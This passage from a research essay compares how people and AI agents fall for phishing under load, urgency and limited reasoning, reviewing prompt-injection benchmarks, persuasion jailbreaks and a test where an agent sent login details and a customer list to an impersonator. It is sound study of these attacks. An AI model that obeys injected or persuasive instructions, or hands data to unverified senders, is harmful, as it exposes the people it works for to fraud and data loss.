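| Absent check | If the deadline disappears from the email, the agent should pay just as often. |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A larger reasoning budget might also compensate for a capacity limit by helping an agent find the misspelt address among sixty emails. An unusually worded deadline might reduce payments because the model doesn't recognise it as a deadline. The explanations can also combine, for example in an agent that rarely checks new accounts and checks even less often when its context window is crowded.

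Four of the explanations have rough human counterparts. An agent with a capacity limit resembles a distracted reader who takes in less from each glance, and one that reasons too little resembles a hurried reader who decides on less evidence. An agent with a goal trade-off resembles an employee who approves doubtful requests because queries delay work, and one with no check resembles someone who never thinks of checking, busy or not. Learned imitation, by contrast, could reproduce the human pattern very closely without sharing its cause. The agent would pay more often under a deadline only because people do, not because it was short of time or attention.

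### Arguing from people to agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in some respects and one of them has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. The argument from busy people to busy agents also needs an assumption about causes, which people often leave unstated:

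1. People and AI agents both read emails, act on requests and have limits on what they can process.
2. Cognitive load and time pressure make people worse at judging phishing.
3. Load and time pressure do this because of features that agents share with people.
4. Therefore, a crowded context window or a small reasoning budget probably makes agents worse at judging phishing.

The first premise is true if we take "limits" loosely. The second has fairly good laboratory support for deadlines, but weaker support for memory load and little for fuller inboxes. The third premise is the weakest.

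Without the third premise, the argument relies on similarities that may be irrelevant. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected to the feature we infer, and that there be no known difference in the properties and causes that matter.

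The phishing argument does not clearly meet either requirement. Psychologists have not settled why load and haste harm people's judgement, so nobody can yet say which features an agent would have to share. There are also known differences between people and agents, such as speed. If the timber email arrives at 11:58, the clerk has two minutes to deal with it, but an agent may need only seconds to read it and look up the rule. Even if every premise were true, it would not follow that an urgency cue such as "before noon" makes an agent careless.

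The same problem arises when scientists use animals to learn about people. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews a book on the subject by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Steel prefers to compare the causal process in animals and people stage by stage, rather than assume that a finding carries over unless we know of a relevant difference. Under that assumption, the less we know, the easier the inference becomes. For example, aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. They couldn't ethically give aflatoxins to people, so they compared how the three species break the poisons down. Mice detoxify them very effectively at a stage where rats and humans don't, which made rats the better guide to humans.

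A similar comparison for email would test whether the sender's address reaches the reader, whether it affects the reader's judgement, and whether that judgement affects the action. The effect on judgement is hard to observe in an agent. Its written reasoning may mention the address, but Richardson and colleagues warn that such text is at best a partial and unreliable record of how a model reached its answer.

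Steel also discusses whether this kind of reasoning may be circular. To know that two processes match, we may need to know so much about the second that we no longer need the first. This problem is serious when direct experiments would be unethical, but less serious for AI agents, since a researcher can send one thousands of fake invoices without hurting anyone. The argument from analogy is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. Benjamin Franklin did this in 1749. He listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, then wrote "Let the experiment be made" to test whether pointed metal would attract lightning too.

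### Psychological words and human standards

Some researchers worry that psychological words mislead when we apply them to models. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) call for careful and consistent language when comparing artificial and biological intelligence. In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) argues that there was never a good reason to call a model's intermediate text "reasoning", and suggests "so-called reasoning" instead. In phishing research, calling a crowded context window "cognitive load" would assume the similarity to human cognition that researchers are trying to test.

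One reply is to define each term by what an experimenter changes or counts. For example, an agent "knows" a rule if it states the rule correctly when asked. Boots takes this approach. Reminding the model of an earlier, limited agreement raised its rate of unauthorised requests from 43% to 97%, but Boots does not conclude that the model has anything like a human desire for consistency. Jessica also accepts that psychological words can be useful. When we say a dog wants to go out, we can predict what it will do without deciding whether it consciously wants anything.

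But even writers who define their terms carefully can slip into psychological language. Jiang and Tang say that their "agentic pressure" is not a psychological state, yet they write that models "consciously override" constraints and that an agent adjusts its "moral compass". Counting violations and reading the agents' explanations can't establish either claim. It is safer to use separate terms, such as "cognitive load" for people and "crowded context" for agents, until experiments show that the two work alike.

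On the other hand, requiring the same cause may hold machines to an unfairly human standard. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays fraudsters has a real weakness, whether or not the cause is the same as in people.

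The same cause is necessary only for the further claim that the agent has the *same* weakness as people. A company that accepts this claim may give its agents the remedies that work for its staff, but the invented Agent B would gain nothing from a phishing reminder. An agent could meet this standard without neurons or human feelings. If it overlooked the sender's address because other material competed with it, and removing that material helped both the agent and the clerk for that reason, it would be reasonable to say they shared a cause.

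Comparisons can also be unfair in other ways, as Millière and Rathkopf point out. They describe a study in which people did better than language models on complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that failing one test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. For phishing, a fair comparison would give the clerk and the agent the same sender details, rules and means of contacting the supplier.

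## Crowded contexts, competing tasks and short reasoning budgets

An accounts clerk holding a bank account number in her head may lose a digit when someone interrupts her. An interruption can't damage a number in an AI agent's context window, but the agent may still fail to use it, because other text competes with it or because the agent has too little room to reason. Competing text and limited room to reason are the closest machine equivalents of cognitive load and time pressure. Researchers have tested both, but mostly with puzzles and prompt injections rather than phishing.

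### How a model uses its context

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of the network's many layers, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from itself and the tokens before it. The model gives each of these tokens a score, s, for how well it matches what the current token needs, and converts the scores into weights:

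weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes a share from the others. Suppose the wrong letter in the timber supplier's address gets a score of 5, unrelated text scores 0, and parts of other suppliers' addresses score 4. The weight on the wrong letter then depends on what else is in the window:

| Other text in the window | Weight on the wrong letter |
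|---|---|
| 100 unrelated tokens | 60% |
| 1,000 unrelated tokens | 13% |
| 10,000 unrelated tokens | 1.5% |
| 100 unrelated tokens and 10 similar ones | 19% |

The ten similar tokens take as much weight as about 550 unrelated ones. Real models are less fragile, because they compute many sets of scores in parallel and training can widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant text. If the wrong letter scored 10 instead of 5, it would keep 69% of the weight among 10,000 unrelated tokens. So a long context doesn't necessarily cause errors, but errors are more likely when the relevant text resembles the text around it.

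Human working memory holds about seven items, by a classic estimate, and a person who loses one has to look it up or work it out again. By contrast, a model that overlooks a fact in its context at one step still has it word for word at the next, and a more pointed question may be enough to make the model use it.

The software around a model can still delete text. When a long task fills the context window, some agents replace the older material with a summary, which is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction can silently erase safety constraints. A summary of the furniture maker's instructions might keep "pay suppliers' invoices" but drop the rule about making a phone call before paying into a new account, and the model could not recover that rule by paying closer attention to its context.

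### Five ways of adding load

Cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from a task's difficulty, from extraneous load, which comes from how the task is presented. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested whether presentation alone affects language models, using five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

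The models solved maths problems, reasoning chains and analogies. In a typical maths problem, Julia has 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets back 19 and loses 10, and the model works out how many are left. In the reasoning chains, one invented sediment turns into another over five steps, and the model traces the last back to the first. In the analogies, the model is given pairs such as "nevada : ho" and "las vegas : !ho", infers that the second code adds an exclamation mark, and applies the rule to a new pair.

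Most prompts contained several problems, but the model had to answer only the one repeated at the end. Gupta and colleagues kept that problem the same and changed its presentation in five ways. They added more problems to ignore, made those problems more similar to the target, set a second task, shuffled the steps, or replaced an explicit detail with one the model had to infer. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models before and after each change:

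| Change | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 other problems added | 89.3% → 86.8% | 93.3% → 90.8% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| Other problems made more similar | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| Second task: remember three words | 88.3% → 88.5% | 97.2% → 95.9% | 45.0% → 38.5% |
| Second task: count each "the" | 88.3% → 82.2% | 97.2% → 94.8% | 45.0% → 40.8% |
| Second task: multiply 34 by 26 | 88.3% → 85.1% | 97.2% → 94.3% | 45.0% → 38.6% |
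| Steps shuffled across problems | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
| A detail left to infer | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

Shuffling the steps caused some of the largest drops in accuracy, although it added no text. The steps kept their labels, so the model could still work out each one's problem and position. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled steps only within each problem, maths accuracy fell by about 13 points, to 76.3%, compared with 34 points when they shuffled steps across problems. An inbox sorted by time of arrival also mixes messages from many separate conversations. An agent that reads sixty emails in that order may have more trouble than one that reads the same emails grouped by sender.

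Similar distractors hurt the model's performance when it could confuse them with the target. One similar maths problem, for example, was also about Julia, but with cookies instead of scones. Similar distractors did no harm in the chains, where the question named a sediment that appeared in only one chain. This suggests that an agent checking the timber supplier's bank details would have more trouble with sixty emails about other suppliers' accounts than with sixty newsletters, though Gupta and colleagues did not test anything like that.

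The memory task resembles the digit-memory experiments on people. On average it left maths accuracy unchanged, but Llama 3.1 gained 14.5 points while four others lost between 1 and 6. Without Llama, the average fell from 95.8% to 92.4%. Llama was by far the weakest at maths without a second task (58.5%), and it also improved by 11.5 points when the second task was multiplication. The second task may therefore have changed how Llama wrote its answers rather than how much it had to process.

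The comparison with people is also weak because the models didn't have to hold anything in memory. The prompt told them to "silently remember" TIGER, RED and JULY, but the words stayed in the context window, where the models could copy them at the end. Gupta and colleagues scored only the answer to the main problem, so their results don't show how well the models did the second task. Psychologists usually check this, because people can keep up their performance on one task by neglecting the other.

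The analogy results need even more caution. The prompt listed three possible rules, so random guessing among them would be right a third of the time, and several of the averages are near or below that. When the other examples were similar, they involved the same kind of relation as the target but followed a different rule. The prompt template doesn't label which examples go with the final question, so some of the fall to 21% may come from an ambiguous question rather than from load.

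Gupta and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two open ones on questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They scored answers from 0 to 100, mostly by how much the wording overlapped with a reference answer. For the contracts, the models first saw only the paragraph containing the answer, then the same paragraph among 49 random ones from other contracts. GPT-5's score fell from 68.5 to 40.8 and Claude's from 78.0 to 53.6.

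Some of the random paragraphs may have contained a clause that also fitted the question, since contracts cover much the same ground. But this can't explain the whole drop, because scores fell further, to 29.1 and 40.5, when the researchers used similar paragraphs and excluded those labelled as answers to the same type of question. GPT-5's score on the scientific papers also fell, from 42.3 to 29.0, when it had the second task of answering questions about other papers in the prompt.

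### A score for load

Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of load inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, its layers produce lists of numbers called activations. The researchers reduced these to 30 measurements, such as how large the activations were and how much they changed between layers. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish high-load from low-load versions of the same problems. Its output, the Extraneous Load Score, is available before the model starts writing.

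The score detects most of the changes well. Given a random high-load prompt and a random low-load one, it ranks them correctly more than 99% of the time when they differ in the number of distractors, the presence of a second task or the order of the steps. This falls to 92% for similar distractors and 71% for missing details.

High detection rates don't show that the changes all use up the same limited capacity. For instance, a second task adds a distinctive paragraph to the prompt, and the network may have learned to recognise that paragraph. Gupta and colleagues tested this by leaving one type of load out of the training at a time. The score was close to chance when the omitted type was similar distractors (58%), second tasks (46%) or missing details (47%). They conclude that no single internal pattern captures all five types of load.

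The score also hardly responds to difficulty. Harder maths problems lowered accuracy by 17 points and harder analogies by 57, but the score changed by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load, and in opposite directions for the two types. Gupta and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to measure presentation alone. But the score is then better understood as a way to detect awkward prompts than as a measure of how full working memory is, since in people difficulty and poor presentation are supposed to fill the same working memory.

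Reducing the predicted load score improved answers slightly. The researchers steered two Qwen models as they read contracts and papers, weakening the component of their activations associated with higher predicted load. Across 12 combinations of model, document type and load, this improved answers by an average of 0.42 points, compared with −0.03 for steering in a random direction. Only one of the 12 gains was more than twice its standard error. The 49 random paragraphs had lowered the two models' results on the contracts by 26 and 29 points, so steering recovered very little of the loss.

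### Saturation and leftover interference

An earlier benchmark paper, *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025), proposes two mechanisms for such losses. The first is context saturation, which occurs when relevant and irrelevant text together exceed a model's working capacity, and performance should then drop sharply. The second is attentional residue, which is interference from earlier material that continues to attract attention after the model has moved on to something else.

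Adapala gave five models 200 questions that required them to combine several facts, and mixed in passages from unrelated documents. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash produced results that are easy to interpret. Three of the other models answered every question wrong even without irrelevant text, and GPT-4o initially left out the final answer about a third of the time. Gemini's accuracy was:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
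|---|---|
| Relevant text only | 85% |
| Padded with neutral filler | 82% |
| 20% irrelevant passages, mixed in | 82% |
| 50% irrelevant passages, mixed in | 78% |
| 80% irrelevant passages, mixed in | 72% |
| Irrelevant passages all placed first | 78% |

The decline as irrelevant passages were added is statistically significant but gradual, whereas Adapala's formula implies a sudden fall once a prompt exceeds the model's capacity. A gradual average could still hide sudden failures on individual questions if some questions use more capacity than others, but the reported averages can't show whether this happened. They are at least as consistent with the attention example, in which each addition dilutes the rest a little more.

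Neutral filler made no significant difference, so length alone probably didn't cause the decline. The actual cause is less clear. The filler came from literature and the irrelevant passages came from other documents. Neither helped answer the question, but the passages may have looked more like possible sources of an answer, which would match Gupta and colleagues' finding that confusable material does the most harm.

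The evidence for residue is weaker. Putting all the irrelevant passages first lowered accuracy by 7 points, which was not significant (p = .12). The drop was larger when the earlier material resembled the task (a correlation of 0.42), but similar material would compete for attention even without residue. Adapala defines residue as an overlap in attention weights but reports only accuracy and a measure of similarity between tasks. Whatever the mechanism is, it differs from what happens when a person is still thinking about the last meeting, because the earlier text remains in the model's context in full and the model can attend to it at any point.

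### Rules in long contexts

An agent that reads email has to keep following its instructions as well as find facts. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that as the context grows, agents become less reliable at following rules that forbid something, but not rules that require something. The furniture maker could write its rule as "never pay into a new account without phoning" or "phone the supplier before paying into a new account". The second version should hold up better if the difference comes from wording, but rewording may not help if it comes from whether the agent has to refrain from an action or perform one.

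*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests whether agents still refuse unsafe requests when given between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, relevant or irrelevant text, or other tasks, and came before or after the task description. Refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others at the same length. A simple capacity limit might explain why some models refused less, but not why others refused more. A rise in refusals isn't necessarily an improvement either, because an agent that can no longer follow a long prompt may also refuse legitimate requests, just as a person who deletes every email to avoid phishing loses the legitimate ones too.

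### Less room to reason

A deadline shortens an agent's reasoning only if its software gives it a smaller reasoning budget. The budget matters because a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing intermediate text lets it do more computation before it has to act and record partial results. Limiting the number of steps an agent may take would also create time pressure, since phoning a supplier takes at least one step, but the experiments here varied only the reasoning.

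In early 2025, it looked as if more reasoning made models harder to attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the models did arithmetic while an attacker tried to make them answer 42 by inserting text they had been told to ignore. In another, they looked up facts on web pages containing injected instructions to output "COMPROMISED". The attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases almost never succeeded.

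The benefit depended on a clear rule. When attackers asked for harmful information and the policy left room for interpretation, they often found a wording that got the model to comply, however long it reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague one. In the timber case, "phone before paying into a new account" is clear, so extra reasoning should help the agent follow it. Deciding whether an unusual but plausible email really came from the supplier is harder, and more reasoning might not settle it.

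Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, controlled the budget more directly, setting it at between 100 and 16,000 tokens for open models. If a model reached the limit, the software ended its reasoning and added "Final Answer:". If it stopped early, the software added "Wait," to keep it going. The models received a main task and data that contained an unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B ignored that instruction about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and about 75% of the time with the largest.

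Wu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the prompt, which included an explicit instruction not to follow instructions in the data. Extra reasoning gave the models more opportunity to recognise that this rule applied. Extra reasoning made little difference on requests for harmful information, where the models had no such instruction. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of these requests at every reasoning budget.

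These budgets also differ from the deadlines in human experiments. A person who can see a countdown can decide what to check first, but Wu and colleagues' software cut the model off wherever it was, perhaps halfway through a sentence about the instruction it should have ignored. A model that had learned to work within 100 tokens might do better with the same budget.

Longer reasoning can also create new risks. If each token has a small chance p of revealing a secret or doing something else the attacker wants, the chance of this happening at least once in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With p at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found the same trend when they examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. As one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning budget grew, the share of cases in which the injected instruction did not affect its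 reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. This is a danger when outsiders can read the reasoning, or when the model can use tools before it has finished reasoning.

### When reasoning makes an agent less safe

Newer results show that reasoning can make an agent's final actions less safe as well. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, Slack messages, office work and travel. The injected instruction posed as a message from the user. The researchers took agents to the point where they had just read it, then ran the rest of the task several times with and without reasoning. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

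| Model and tasks | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four types | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% |

Reasoning made both Qwen models more resistant to attacks but made Nemotron and Gemini much more vulnerable. Nemotron may have been safe without reasoning partly because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. Zaremba and colleagues found that in some of their tests, attacks at first succeeded more often as models reasoned more. They suggest that following an attacker's instructions also takes a minimum amount of computation. This explanation is less likely for Gemini, which already complied with most attacks without reasoning.

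The evidence-accumulation model, which describes a decision as a running total of evidence, suggests how extra reasoning could backfire. Waiting for more evidence makes a judge more accurate only if the evidence tends to point the right way. If a message impersonating the user is so convincing that further thought tends to make it seem more genuine, then v, the average rate at which evidence builds towards the correct decision, is negative. With v at −0.5, raising the threshold separation, a, from 1 to 2 lowers the share of correct decisions from 38% to 27%, so a deadline would protect such a judge by limiting how long it deliberates.

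Jia and colleagues' other measurements support the idea that the decision develops during the reasoning. The situation in which Qwen3-8B read the injection accounted for 91% of the variation in whether it complied without reasoning, but only 62% with reasoning. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for about a third of the remaining variation, and the first 70% for about three-fifths. The agents discussed the injection early on in most of the runs where they complied and in nearly half of those where they resisted. They often noticed the suspicious text and then followed its instructions, so a check that only draws attention to the text might not be enough.

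The experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning, so it does not test how the size of a reasoning budget affects compliance. All the agents in the table also started from histories that Qwen3-8B had produced, so the other models were continuing work they had not begun. Outcomes varied between runs, and two runs of the same task with reasoning had the same outcome between 65% and 94% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. In travel, where reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance by about 5 points, running each task only once would have shown the opposite effect 14% of the time.

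A long chain of reasoning takes up space in the context window and can become a distraction. Fortune (2025) reports a study in which attackers filled a model's reasoning with harmless material before a harmful request. Their success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to at least 80% with extended reasoning. A bigger reasoning budget could therefore help an agent with a crowded window find the relevant fact, but also add to the crowding.

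Published tests of stronger models offer little evidence about how reasoning budgets affect their vulnerability. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, with Anthropic's safeguards on. Across 129 test environments, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and never without it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts against other developers' models, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most robust and between 24% and 53% against most. But every model in that comparison used extended reasoning, so the results don't show what a smaller budget would do.

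### The missing tests on phishing

In most existing phishing tests, language models judge one item at a time. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), the best model detected 93.86% of 19,131 real phishing websites, but none of the models had to handle sixty other messages or make a payment at the same time.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a test of reasoning, because it compares a prompt that asks for step-by-step analysis with two that don't. But all three prompts tell the model to output only "Phishing Email" or "Safe Email", so a model without hidden reasoning that obeyed would write no analysis. The step-by-step prompt also includes a list of warning signs, which one of the other prompts lacks, so any difference between those two could come from the list. The list includes urgent language, so the test can't show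 how a model would react to urgency without being told that it is suspicious.

The experiments on load, by contrast, do vary how crowded the context is, but the model's task is to find one right answer, not to decide whom to trust. Their accuracy scores therefore can't show whether a crowded context would make an agent worse at telling phishing from genuine email (a lower d′) or more willing to believe every sender (a higher c). Gupta and colleagues note that agents' work may also involve kinds of load that their experiments did not test.

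Injection tests don't fill the gap either, because an agent can be good at resisting injected commands but worse at judging plausible requests. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5.1 as its most robust yet on the external injection benchmark, but found that it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

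## Urgent requests and pressured goals in AI agents

The words "before noon" in the timber supplier's email only add a few tokens to an AI agent's context window. The software still allows the agent the same reasoning budget. A model might write less reasoning before acting when a message sounds urgent, but the cause would be the wording rather than a lack of time.

Any effect an urgent email has on an agent must therefore come from how the model has learned to respond to urgent wording or from how the deadline changes the task, rather than from too little time to inspect the email. For example, the deadline may pass before anyone at the timber merchant's answers the phone. Researchers use "pressure" for both urgent wording and goals that an agent can't reach within its rules, but the two need separate experiments.

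### Persuasion in conversation

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested persuasive wording on three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). They asked the models for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion from the work of psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, they wrote one request that used the principle and a control request of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, totaling 126,000 conversations.

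Overall, the persuasive versions raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The results for each principle were:

| Principle | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (what others do) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Scarcity is the principle closest to urgency, since it includes a shortage of time. Both versions of the published example looked like an automated request from one program to another, but the scarcity version added a countdown to a system shutdown. Compliance rose by nine points with scarcity.

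The nine-point estimate is precise, with 9,000 conversations for each version, but it applies to only one pair of wordings. Many experiments on how people respond to urgent emails have the same weakness. Compliance with the control requests ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced, so the format of a request may matter as much as the technique in it. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on their wording of each one.

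The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which meant persuasion could change the outcome. A countdown might have no effect on a request that a model always refuses. Because all the requests were objectionable, the figures would be the same whether a model had become more willing to help with anything or worse at recognising harmful requests. The requests also came from the model's own user, whereas a phishing email comes from a stranger while the agent is working for someone else.

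Meincke and colleagues don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think imitation is the most plausible explanation. In human writing, people often defer to experts and keep their commitments, and a model learns which responses tend to follow such cues. Further training then rewards answers that human raters find polite and cooperative. The researchers call the resulting behaviour "parahuman". They did not test the same requests on people, so their experiment doesn't establish how closely the models' responses match human ones.

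The models sometimes recognised a technique in one conversation but complied in others that used it. One reasoning trace included the remark that the user was trying to "butter me up". An earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering, found a larger rise in compliance, from 33.4% to 72.1%. Reasoning may explain part of the difference, but the earlier experiment also used a smaller model and an easier request (to insult the user).

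### Phishing emails sent to an agent

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes a test closer to the timber email. Varonis built an agent called Pinchy on the OpenClaw platform and gave it a Gmail inbox full of invented business documents. One part of the agent read each email and planned a response, and another carried out the plan with a browser, a command line and Google's office tools. Varonis tried two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of instructions. The first set covered only productivity, and the second also told the agent to beware of phishing and verify senders before acting on their requests.

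| Email | Productivity instructions only | Security instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", a team lead, needs login details during a production problem | Sent them | Sent them |
| A colleague needs the week's customer list for a presentation | Sent it | Sent it |
| A $100 gift card is waiting behind a link | Clicked and entered invented details | Blocked |
| A timesheet application wants access to the Google account | Blocked | Blocked |

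Varonis blames urgency for the first failure, saying that the agent put solving the emergency ahead of checking who had written and later acknowledged the mistake. But the agent sent the customer list just as readily, and Dan's email asking for it mentioned no emergency. Dan said only that he was working from home and couldn't get into the customer database, and Varonis's summary describes his email as "casual".

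The agent's failure to verify who was asking would explain both failures, since anyone with a plausible story could have obtained the data. To show that the emergency mattered, Varonis would have needed to test a calm version of Dan's email and find that it failed where the urgent one succeeded. The agent's later admission can't replace that comparison, because a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable.

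The agent did carry out other checks. For the timesheet application, it extracted the address Google would have sent it to after login, visited the site and judged it suspicious. It seems to have been good at examining links but bad at checking whether Dan was who he claimed to be. However, this evidence comes from only four emails, and Varonis, which sells security products, does not report how often it repeated each test.

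### Urgency in larger benchmarks

Wu and colleagues ran many more tests, on agents that browse the web. They built 500 tasks in which a page contained one of five kinds of lure, and gave the tasks to five open-source agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o. Urgency lures, which included countdown timers and limited quotas, succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five kinds. The most successful lures, at about 76%, were requests that posed as the next step of the task and requests from a supposedly trusted source.

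Results varied widely around the average. Urgency was the most effective lure against the framework Browser Use (83%) and the least effective against Skyvern-AI (43%). Both used GPT-4o, so the difference probably comes from the software and instructions around the model. Calling GPT-4o vulnerable to urgency would therefore leave out much of what determines whether the lure works.

These rates also don't show how much urgency added. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked agents to register for a course and put an unsafe step at the end of the form. Agents completed that step 55% of the time with no lure, and 78% of the time when the page said registration required it. If an urgency lure replaced that sentence and succeeded 60% of the time, nearly all of those successes would come from agents that would have complied without it. Wu and colleagues tested authority by removing words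 such as "official" and "government", which lowered the success rate by 14.3%, but they did not run the same test on urgent words.

In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, urgent emails were, if anything, less dangerous to agents. The researchers used a language model to revise the instructions for writing phishing emails, keeping changes that made a particular agent fail more often. They then had a model label the persuasion techniques in 180 of the resulting test emails. Agents were less likely to miss emails that used scarcity or urgency (a correlation of −0.20) and less likely to comply with them (−0.15). They were more likely to miss emails that appealed to an existing commitment or continued a piece of work (0.24) and more likely to comply with them (0.14).

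These correlations don't separate a technique's effect from the robustness of the agent it targeted. Each of the six agents received emails tailored to it, so a technique that happened to appear often in emails for a robust agent would look ineffective. For a more direct comparison, the researchers took a set of writing instructions that combined the most successful techniques and relied on commitment, and replaced the commitment with authority and urgency. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then detected every phishing email and complied with none.

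Perfect detection could simply mean that the agents had become suspicious of everything. Tan and colleagues don't list the false alarms, but their overall susceptibility score makes it possible to work them out. The score is

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F1)

where D is the detection rate, C is the compliance rate and F1 is the combined measure of missed phishing and false alarms. For GPT-5.4 and the urgent emails, D is 1, C is 0 and J is 0.0345, so F1 is about 0.83. The published rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests 12 phishing emails in each batch, with about as many genuine ones. An F1 of 0.83 then means that the agent also flagged five genuine emails. The same calculation for the other batches gives:

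| Phishing emails rely on | GPT-5.4: phishing flagged | GPT-5.4: genuine flagged | Gemini 3.5 Flash: phishing flagged | Gemini 3.5 Flash: genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Commitment removed | 7 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Authority and urgency instead | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

When the phishing emails were made urgent, neither agent flagged more genuine emails than it had with the original set. Both distinguished phishing from genuine emails better, which in signal-detection terms means a higher d′ and not just a lower c. When the phishing emails used commitment, GPT-5.4 flagged more genuine emails than phishing ones. Flagging here includes archiving, so the agent may have archived routine mail while answering phishing emails that looked like ongoing work.

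Much of the improvement came from removing commitment, before urgency was added, and the batches are tiny. Authority and urgency were also added together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The original instructions came from a search for weaknesses, whereas nobody had tuned the urgent version, so an attacker who spent as much effort on urgent emails might find some that work.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, put the hurry somewhere else, in the standing instructions that a developer gives an agent. He had 11 models decide whether to follow or block the links in 1,000 phishing and 1,000 genuine emails, under ten different sets of instructions. One set described an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. The table shows the average results for four of the sets, with d′ and c estimated as if the 11 models were a single judge:

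| Instructions | Phishing blocked | Genuine blocked | d′ (approx.) | c (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 57% | 23% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Avoid delays | 45% | 26% | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Be helpful | 60% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Security first | 93% | 57% | 1.30 | −0.83 |

Telling the models to avoid delays made them worse at distinguishing phishing from genuine email and slightly more trusting. Lyu and colleagues found a similar drop in sensitivity in people with a time limit. But the models had the same emails and the same computation in every condition, and they only had to give a one-digit verdict, so the instruction is very unlikely to have worked by cutting their reasoning short. The instruction to be helpful lowered d′ by almost as much without asking for speed. Perhaps any role that emphasises service makes a model worse at using evidence of fraud.

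The set of emails can't show how models respond to urgency, because Litvak kept urgent language, requests for verification and requests for passwords out of all the genuine emails. Every urgent email in the set was therefore fraudulent, and a model could block them all without blocking a genuine one. At the furniture maker, the same model would also block the real timber supplier whenever it sent an urgent email about an overdue invoice. Tornblad and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on people by including both genuine and fraudulent urgent emails, and a benchmark for agents could do the same.

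### An appeal to an earlier agreement

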